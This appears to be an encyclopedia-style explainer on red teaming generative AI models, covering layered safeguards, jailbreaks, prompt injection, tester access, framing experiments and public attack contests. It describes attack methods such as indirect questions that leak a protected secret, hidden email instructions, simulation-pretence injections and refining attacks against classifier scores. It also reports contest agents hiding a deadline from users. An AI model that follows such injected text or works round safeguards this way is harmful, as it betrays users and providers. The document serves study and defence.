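# Red teaming of generative AI models and how providers use outside researchers' findings

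## What red teaming is and what it tests

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to cause serious failures in an AI system. Much of it now concerns generative models, which produce text, images, sound or computer code. A provider is a company that trains such a model and offers it to users, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Testers aim to find failures before someone who would misuse them does, so that the provider can fix them. Some red teamers are the provider's own staff. External red teamers include independent researchers, security firms, competition entrants, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The provider invites or pays some of them, while others work without its knowledge.

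*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would and report the weak points. AI companies took the term from computer security. OpenAI engaged outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022, and in August 2023 thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by getting one to confidently give a wrong answer to a sum.

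Red teaming of AI models is usually narrower than the military and security practice it is named after. A military or security red team imitates a particular enemy attacking a whole organisation, whereas the DEF CON participants typed into a chat box. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an explainer after the event called *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* It likens the DEF CON exercise to stress-testing software and warns regulators against using "red teaming" for every kind of AI test. Majumdar and colleagues want to restore the older, wider sense, with red teams questioning a product before anyone builds it. But the narrower sense has mostly prevailed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined the practice as structured testing that looks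 for "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

### Why a language model is hard to test

Someone testing a tax program can enter an income and compare the result with a known correct answer. Software engineers call whatever separates a pass from a fail a test oracle, and it is the hard part of testing language models. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) attributes this difficulty to four properties: outputs are open-ended, one input has many valid answers, context changes what counts as a good one, and results vary between runs. Inputs are also open-ended. Terragni thinks real confidence often takes millions of test inputs, because small changes in phrasing can matter a lot and failures can be sparse.

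Responses vary between runs because a model chooses each next piece of text at random from a weighted list. The same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. Even with this randomness turned off, identical prompts can still produce different responses because of the hardware and the implementation, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods.

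If an attack works one time in twenty and each try is independent, a red teamer who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time. The probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure, therefore means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker gets.

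Red teaming also requires deciding what counts as a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about weak points in national plans against biological threats. A good answer would help a student or a health official, but it could also inform an attacker. Whether the model failed by answering depends on the provider's rule and on how the person grading the answer interprets it.

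Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that testers construct what counts as harmful through their choice of prompts, categories and measures. The well-known datasets they compared define harm differently. One from 2022 uses human raters' judgments, AdvBench uses breaches of the model's own safety constraints, and HarmBench uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A reply could therefore fail under one and pass under another. Some replies, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, would presumably fail under all of them. But even these clear cases need a grader who knows enough chemistry to tell working instructions from plausible nonsense, and OpenAI observed in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that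 graders need more knowledge as models improve.

Flaws in AI models are also often harder to repair than ordinary security flaws. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that ordinary flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control, and that a small code change often removes them. Nobody can trace a language model's flaw to a faulty line of code. Sinha and colleagues call many AI flaws unpatchable, but acknowledge that computer security has a few unpatchable flaws too. One example is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers have never fully fixed and instead contain by making attacks harder.

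### Neighbouring kinds of test

Red teaming, in the sense that matters most to providers, tests whether a model's safeguards hold, while a capability evaluation measures what the model can do. A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from causing harm, such as safety training, filters, monitoring, limits on access, or account bans. OpenAI makes this distinction in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It asked a panel of experts to work through their own biological scenarios with its models and score how much the help would add to a novice's abilities. OpenAI does not count that as red teaming, because the experts had no safeguard to attack. They used a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that trusted testers receive so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

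Each result is hard to interpret without the other. A successful attack matters little if it yields only information available in any library, but the same attack matters a lot if the model can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work.

A benchmark gives models comparable scores on a fixed set of tasks, while red teamers look for failures that no such set covers. For example, outside testers of the speech features in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, a failure that benchmark designers would have been unlikely to anticipate. Ahmad and colleagues describe turning red teamers' findings into automated evaluations. The prompts then work like a benchmark, and are good for checking that an old failure hasn't returned but much less useful for finding a new one.

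Penetration testing means breaking into computers with the owner's permission. It can leave the model untested, as when a tester copies a customer database through a badly configured server. Talking a chatbot into abusive language tests the model but involves no break-in. The two kinds of testing have developed in separate communities. Sinha and colleagues cite a review in which none of the 69 papers on security red teaming recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teaming reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that security teams do routinely. They want the two practices merged because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Others hold that AI flaws are different enough to need their own reporting centres and reward schemes. Sinha and colleagues seem to be right about models that read email and run code, since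 the weakness may well lie in the connection between model and software.

### The layers a request passes through

Providers use several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work. This is called defence in depth. In a hypothetical example, a publisher has given a provider the manuscript of an unreleased detective novel, and the provider's rule is that its chatbot may reveal the murderer only to the publisher's staff. A curious reader asks the chatbot who the murderer is.

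Account and access checks are the first layer, and they determine who may use which model and for what. For example, they give permission to an editor's account but not to the reader's. This layer fails if the reader borrows an editor's password or opens a new account after losing one.

The question then goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a smaller model that reads inputs, outputs or internal signals and flags or blocks harmful exchanges. The input classifier may miss a question in a form unlike anything in its training examples. It may also block a user who only wants to discuss the murderer in a different book published long ago. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive, and users notice false positives far more than they notice attacks.

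If the question gets through, it reaches the model, which the provider has trained to refuse such requests. Trained refusals fail when the wording or the story around a request leads the model to treat it as legitimate. An output classifier then reads the answer as the model writes it. The classifier would probably catch the murderer's name, but it might miss a reply that clears every other suspect, because whoever wrote the rule may never have decided whether a hint counts.

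Monitoring comes last, after the user has seen the model's answers. Software and staff review past conversations, and if they notice that one user has asked the same thing in forty ways, they close the account.

Deployed systems combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation touches on biology or computer security, and a slower reasoning model that examines only the flagged conversations and blocks high-risk responses. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers monitor the network's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it. Verified security professionals can apply for looser limits. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the safeguards around its more capable models makes outsiders'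 findings part of the plan, listing a scheme that pays outsiders for reports and a rapid-response process alongside classifiers, later monitoring and access controls.

Layered safeguards add protection only to the extent that they fail on different requests. OpenAI reports that, on a set of deliberately hard biology cases, its check on prompts caught 87.7% and its check on the model's responses caught 89.7%, with 94.8% caught overall. In computer security, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" counts cases caught by either check, as seems likely, the two checks missed mostly the same security cases, since independent checks would have caught about 95%. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to keep their errors from coinciding.

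A test result therefore also applies only to the layer that the testers attacked. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of computer-security jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the increase. This is a large gain in trained refusals, but it doesn't measure what share of attacks would get through the finished product, with classifiers and account checks in place.

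The last layer, account bans, also produces errors. Anthropic's *System Trust Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned, a little over a tenth of the appeals. There could be more wrongful bans, since most banned users did not appeal. The total number of bans is also a poor measure of how many attackers there were, because it covers every kind of breach, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve.

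### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes it do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so a phrasing that works for one harmful request may fail for another. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks. In computer security, it reasons that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one soon finds the work slow and expensive. The company also accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. How much time and skill a red team needed to find one is therefore more informative than the fact that it found one, which doesn't show that the safeguards are worthless.

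In prompt injection, an attacker's instructions redirect a model from the task it was doing. In the direct form, the user types instructions meant to override those of the company that built the product. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Both are possible because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text.

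Suppose an editor at the publishing house asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's post, and one email contains a hidden instruction to send the last chapter to a stranger. The layers that stopped the curious reader are poorly suited to this attack, because the editor's account is in order, the request is innocent, and sending a chapter is an ordinary task that the model has little reason to refuse. Banning the account would punish the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots developers' reported success rates for this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, within ten attempts on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates fell over the period but remained relatively high. Newer models have since replaced those, so the trend is more informative than the rates themselves.

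### From finding to retest

A finding is of little use until someone acts on it, and there are several stages between planning a test and repairing a flaw. First, someone chooses the testers, the version of the model and the rules. The testers then report any failures they find. Outsiders may report through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports of flaws, or through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the provider privately and publish after an agreed time for repair. In the next stage, called triage, the provider's staff reproduce the failure, judge how severe it is, and decide who must fix it and how fast. They may repair the safeguards around the model or retrain the model through adversarial training, in which it learns from attacks how to resist them.

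Then the testers attack again. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle several times with GPT-5.6. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, and in every round UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for computer security, often within hours.

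## Setting up a red-team exercise

What a red team finds depends heavily on choices the organisers make before testing starts. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI makes these choices for a campaign, their word for a limited effort to test one model or one kind of problem. Staff decide which risks matter, recruit people who understand them, choose which version of the model to give them, and supply an interface and instructions. Afterwards, staff sort through the results and turn some of them into repeatable tests. This is a company's account of its own practice and doesn't compare campaigns organised in different ways, so it is limited as evidence of which methods work.

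### Deciding what to test

The organisers begin with a threat model, which describes who might be harmed, how, and through whose actions. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to start from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The testing method depends on the answer. To check whether a model would help a novice with a biological weapon, testers have to imitate a dishonest and persistent user. Biased hiring advice involves no attacker, so testers would probably learn more about it by submitting the same ordinary application many times under different names.

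To set priorities, staff consider where early tests suggest new abilities, where previous models broke the company's content rules, and how people are likely to use the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, computer security, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and biased portrayals mattered more. The paper's appendix suggests questions for more than a dozen areas, from elections to medicine. Several ask, for example, whether the model makes a task faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise, since a model can know a lot about a subject such as chemistry without doing so.

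OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results, and outside testers then refine or widen the list. This is practical, but a risk nobody at the company has thought of will be tested only if an outsider raises it and is free to pursue it.

The law also restricts the scope of an exercise. Testers cannot lawfully set out to produce sexual images of children, so they test legal content and scenarios that resemble the real danger. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), by the Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, defends these proxies but accepts that they limit what testing can reveal.

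### How scope narrows in practice

Scope can also narrow unintentionally. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found their 22 interviewees by searching public repositories for red-teaming datasets and papers. They identified 107 eligible people and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. Twelve interviewees had built their own datasets, and ten had reused existing ones. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. The results therefore describe academic red teaming much better than red teaming inside providers.

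Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red teaming as a search problem. They tried to find as many different successful attacks as they could among an enormous number of possible prompts. The other two thought of it more as detecting bad content, such as hate speech, and measured results against labelled examples.

People who reused a dataset mostly adopted its definition of harm, and those who selected from one also applied their own priorities. One interviewee focused on illegal activity, which seemed "most important and most straightforward", and included less about fake celebrity news. Another, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Large datasets can also be repetitive. An interviewee who used BeaverTails, which has more than 100 labelled harmful actions, found that most entries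 reworded the same few, so a model could refuse nearly all of them even though it had been tested on very little.

The largest omission was extended conversation, as nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts with single replies. An interviewee who studied longer exchanges reported that a model may refuse an open request for bomb-making instructions but provide them after a conversation in which the user conceals the purpose. Several interviewees also said they needed specialists, for instance to judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate, but none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. They also rarely considered which users were at risk. A test designed for users in general won't detect that a reply harmless to most adults may harm a lonely thirteen-year-old.

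Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who study how people interact with computers, recommend building scenarios around particular communities and situations instead of searching without limits. This would catch failures that the interviewees' methods miss. However, testers learn little about other groups from a scenario written for one, and an open search sometimes turns up failures that nobody would have written a scenario for. The two approaches seem compatible, since a threat model can specify the user and the setting, and testers can then search freely within them.

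### Choosing the testers

Some risks, such as those in biology, chemistry, medicine and law, call for domain experts because only a specialist can judge the model's answers. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments and handle questions about laboratory safety. For child safety, the Technology Coalition recommends including people who know how offenders behave and lawyers who can say which tests are legal.

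Security specialists are the natural choice for testing products that browse the web, run code or log in to accounts, because an attacker may combine a weakness in the model with one in ordinary software. Attacking safeguards often requires knowledge of both attack techniques and the subject the safeguards cover. When UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards, its team included experts in red-teaming techniques and in biosecurity, presumably so that the former could get past the safeguards and the latter could judge whether the answers were dangerous.

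Testers need to know a language or a community to test how a model handles stereotypes, elections and everyday advice. One of the 22 interviewees asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone harms eyesight. In English, the model gave a harsh, sarcastic answer about going blind, while in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Someone testing in only one language would have missed one of these answers. Fluency may not be enough, as an interviewee working abroad struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law at home was different.

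*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Organisers have recruited very different people. Anthropic required no particular expertise of its crowdworkers in a 2022 exercise, whereas researchers at KAIST, a Korean university, sought people with experience of stereotyping in Korea. Pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for an expert, and participants had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

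Red teaming can harm the people who do it, because they have to think like abusers and read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also warn that outside testers often have research or business interests of their own, and that access to an unreleased model gives them an advantage over rivals.

### What each level of access shows

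Anyone with an account can attack the public product, the only version with all the defenses a real attacker would face, including monitoring and bans. But users already have that version, and its refusals and usage limits can hide what the model can do. An early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, can reveal new abilities while the provider still has time to respond. Ahmad and colleagues warn that checkpoints that lack later training are harder to use and may understate what the finished model can do. Failures found in an early checkpoint may also no longer occur in the released model.

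In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers much more than this. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes received model configurations ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also had helpful-only models, which Anthropic says let them score harmful outputs precisely, probably because they could compare what a jailbreak extracted with the full answer.

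Both companies also supplied prototypes of safeguards. Testing a classifier before release can reveal weaknesses while the provider can still redesign it. Anthropic gave the institutes several early versions of its classifiers, along with design documents, a list of known flaws, and detailed content rules that included specific prohibited requests. The documents let testers start with likely weak points, and the rules defined which answers counted as failures.

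Anthropic also showed the testers its classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks every reply that scores above 0.80, and a new wording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.83. An ordinary user sees only another block and may give up, but a tester who can see the scores knows that the change nearly worked. Similarly, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving UK AISI the written reasoning of the company's monitoring models, so that testers could see why a monitor had let something through.

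OpenAI also switched off account bans for UK AISI and selectively disabled other protections. Without bans, testers can keep testing after the system has flagged them dozens of times, and with some protections off they can study one component alone. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. CAISI, by contrast, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released product, which can operate a computer for a user.

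Everyone involved spoke well of the arrangement. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the in-depth access as necessary for the work. Still, there are deeper kinds. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. This includes prompts to helpful-only models and to models with their classifiers switched off.
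- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, the classifiers' responses, or the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data.
- White-box access lets testers examine and alter the model's internal activity in full.

Under this scheme, the institutes mostly received black-box access in 2025, with unusually good information, and the classifier scores counted as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues argue that attacks on a model's internals can expose dangerous abilities that prompts miss. The risks they list include testers working out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, or carrying knowledge from one company to its competitor. A provider can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and giving testers temporary accounts that record what they do.

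The time testers have matters as much as depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, according to Charnock and colleagues, testers tend to rely on existing tools and find the obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Over a longer period, however, the provider may keep changing the model, and the testers may end up describing a version that is never released.

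More companies have since agreed to this kind of access. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Most outsiders get far less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third parties often have only black-box access, and that developers still decide how much they get.

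### Flaws that ordinary attackers might never reach

One objection to giving testers privileged access is that they find flaws no real attacker could. OpenAI concedes that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning, details of the safeguards or an account exempt from bans, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder to reach without them. A provider that repairs every such flaw may neglect flaws that are easier to reach, and a report that testers "broke" a model can mislead the public about how exposed it is.

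OpenAI responds that access made the testing more efficient. Access partly makes up for the testers' lack of time, since a small team has only a few months and many attackers can keep trying for as long as the product exists. It also prevents the provider from relying on secrecy, which fails once a design document leaks or someone guesses how a filter works. The serious flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent did not depend on special conditions. They were in the released product, although early access had helped the team understand it.

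Switching off bans can even help answer the objection, because testers can count how often an attacker would have set off an alarm. UK AISI judged that, towards the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. Monitoring would therefore probably have caught a real attacker who was developing a jailbreak on the live product, and led to a ban. It would be less likely to catch someone who receives a finished jailbreak, because the flags came during development and that person doesn't need to repeat the failed attempts. Attackers might also spread their attempts over many accounts.

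The objection is therefore a good reason to report what access the testers had and to retest each finding from an ordinary account, but it does little to justify withholding access.

### Interfaces and instructions

Testers also need access to the model. An API, which lets programs send prompts directly, suits running thousands of automated attacks. The consumer product more closely reflects what a user would experience. OpenAI has also built platforms that show several replies side by side and ask testers set questions about them. Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling form steers testers towards specific tasks and produces tidier records.

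Instructions also shape what testers do. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets testers explore as they choose. For more structured work, it may specify the areas to test, the threat models and how to present findings. Feffer and colleagues found as much variety elsewhere. Some organisers told people only to make the AI behave badly, while others listed harms and defined each one.

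To measure how much the wording of instructions matters, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment with AI attackers instead of people. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each one to name a particular harm, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific named instructions for making the poison ricin. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model graded the replies on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. After the researchers removed faulty responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

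| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

On average, more detailed instructions made attacks on autonomy and physical harm less successful, while attacks on psychological harm succeeded least often at the middle level of detail. The success rate fell much further for some individual targets. Against Mistral-7B-v0.1, one of the smaller models, attacks on autonomy succeeded 23.8% of the time with broad instructions and 9.7% with the most specific, which Feffer and colleagues attribute to a narrower search. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with either of the narrower kinds. They suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals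 that vaguer requests avoid. Broad instructions may also let the attacker settle for something milder, since the success rate counts mild and grave failures equally. An organiser who needs to know about a specific harm, such as ricin, should ask about it even if the success rate falls.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%), and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%). These comparisons are weaker evidence than the table because the researchers did not vary examples and definitions independently. Both came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts could explain the differences.

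The researchers compared these effects with the effect of changing the target. A typical change in the harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31, so a success rate is not a property of the model alone. Wording also affects whether an attack succeeds, but other factors explain most of the difference between attacks. The features of the instructions that the researchers measured explained only about 6% of the variation in their statistical model, or 10% once it also took account of the harm, the original text and the target.

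The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues used a leading proprietary model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target. It is unknown whether they hold for people. A human tester who reads a definition of harm won't refuse to continue, as a safety-trained model might, and an example could narrow a person's imagination as easily as stimulate it. Either way, the researchers advise organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them, because success rates from exercises with different instructions are not comparable.

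### Recording results and reusing them

OpenAI asks testers to record each finding in a set format. A typical entry contains either the prompt and reply or the whole conversation, the type of risk, a severity rating, and the tester's reasons for that rating. The reasons help other readers understand the rating. For example, a specialist may rate an alarming answer as low risk because the same information is in a textbook.

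Staff then work out whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the reply breaks it. If no policy applies, they have to write one or decide how the model should behave, so a campaign can change the provider's rules as well as its model.

Some findings become automated evaluations. In the DALL-E 3 campaign, testers found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from theirs. A language model rewrites users' requests before passing them to DALL-E 3, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each harmful prompt or rewrote it enough to comply with the policy. Other findings lead providers to test for something new. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters, OpenAI built evaluations of whether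 the model could disguise or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

Numbers from repeatable tests can mislead when compared from one year to the next. The Technology Coalition warns against reading them without context and gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which could come from 1,000 attempts (a 50% failure rate) or 10 million (0.005%). A rising rate may only mean that the testers have become better at finding failures. A company that expects criticism for every failure it reports also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

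## How testers find failures

Once testers have access and instructions, they still have to find an input that makes the model fail. They can search by hand or use a program that writes and tries thousands of inputs. OpenAI uses both methods, separately and in combination.

### Probing by hand

A skilled tester notices something odd, guesses at the cause, and changes one thing at a time to check the guess. In the earlier example of the unreleased detective novel, the chatbot is allowed to reveal the murderer only to the publisher's staff. A tester asks who did it and gets a refusal, then asks who attends the funeral in the last chapter and gets a full guest list. One hypothesis is that the safeguards block direct questions about the murderer but not questions whose answers give the murderer away.

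To test this, the tester asks for the same secret directly and indirectly, while keeping the account, the language and the rest of the conversation the same. If the tester changed all of these at once, a success wouldn't show which change mattered. The tester can also ask a control question, such as who the murderer is in a novel from 1890. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the safeguards are probably blocking a topic, and the refusal may have little to do with the secret itself. A refusal in the model's own words suggests that its training is responsible, while a fixed notice that replaces a half-written answer suggests a classifier.

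Replies vary from run to run, so the tester has to try each wording of a prompt several times. If one wording works once in ten tries and another works three times in ten, the difference could easily be luck. If they work ten and thirty times in a hundred tries, the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

The tester then tries to generalise the attack. They remove parts of the successful prompt one by one to find which part it depends on, and try other secrets, books and models to see how far the weakness extends. If only the funeral question works, the provider has one leak to fix, but if indirect questions work for every protected book, the tester has found a technique that may lead to a universal jailbreak.

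Most people who attack models are less systematic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. The workers tried to get an assistant to say harmful things in open conversations, mostly of one to four exchanges. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to see a failure and gave Anthropic labelled pairs for training. After each conversation they rated their success from 0 to 4.

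About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more effective than others. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but these ratings are not very reliable. When three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, agreement among them and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

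The workers attacked four kinds of model in three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Those models are long obsolete, but the gaps in the crowd's attacks are still instructive. Although the models had learned from computer code, Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. The crowd's data also lacked some types of attack that Anthropic's own staff found successful, such as asking a model to play a malevolent character. Some workers asked how to make bombs or drugs, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one.

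Other workers wrote one fill-in-the-blank insult request and submitted it repeatedly with different words in the blanks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of the quality of their attacks, so reusing a template was a sensible way to earn more per hour.

### Competitions

A competition can pay testers for successful attacks rather than for attempts. In September 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, launched the Arena, a public platform where people compete for prizes by making models break their rules. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the early contests targeted chatbots. He said open models from Chinese companies often failed within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants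 could usually break those too within about a day.

Gray Swan then moved on to agents, models that use tools and take actions for a user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in spring 2025, in which contestants could attack an agent directly in conversation or through indirect prompt injection. Automated judges graded the entries, and human experts could hear appeals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest on indirect prompt injection alone, which Gray Swan ran later in 2025.

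| | Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Indirect prompt injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Published success rate | 12.7% of user sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

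The success rates in the last row are not comparable. The 12.7% is the share of user sessions that succeeded, and a session can contain many attempts. About 3.4% of individual attempts worked, compared with about 3.2% across all models in the later contest. The tasks also differed, since contestants in the later contest usually had to hide what they had done as well as cause harm. In one scenario, an assistant sorting email had to mark an important contract deadline as read and then give the user a summary that left it out.

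In the spring contest, hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks the rate for most models rose close to 100%. Because these attacks had already worked on some model, the figures apply to an attacker with a good collection, and a beginner would do much worse.

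In the later contest, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since had successors. Contestants broke every model at least once, as NIST noted in its summary. Dziemian and colleagues call the success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to discover or guess much of this. But an agent that reads thousands of documents a day gives attackers many chances, even if only 0.5% of attacks succeed.

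For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked. They weren't necessarily finding new weaknesses, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could score again with a slightly altered text.

Dziemian and colleagues looked for such near-copies among the successful attacks and found five groups that worked across several models and scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, which all relied on the pretence that the agent was inside a simulation. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups, including this one, each came from a single contestant. A handful of people may therefore produce the most general findings in a contest with hundreds of entrants. If one of them had not taken part, the organisers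 might have concluded that the models were safer than they were.

Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work best on other models. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the less resistant models, worked on Opus. Contestants could reuse an attack from one model on the next, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, but the agent contest showed the same pattern. A tester looking for a general technique should probably start with the most resistant model.

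### Why fewer people can take part

Gray Swan repeated the injection contest several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet, IPI Black, which offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The targets were agents running in the kind of software that companies deploy, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

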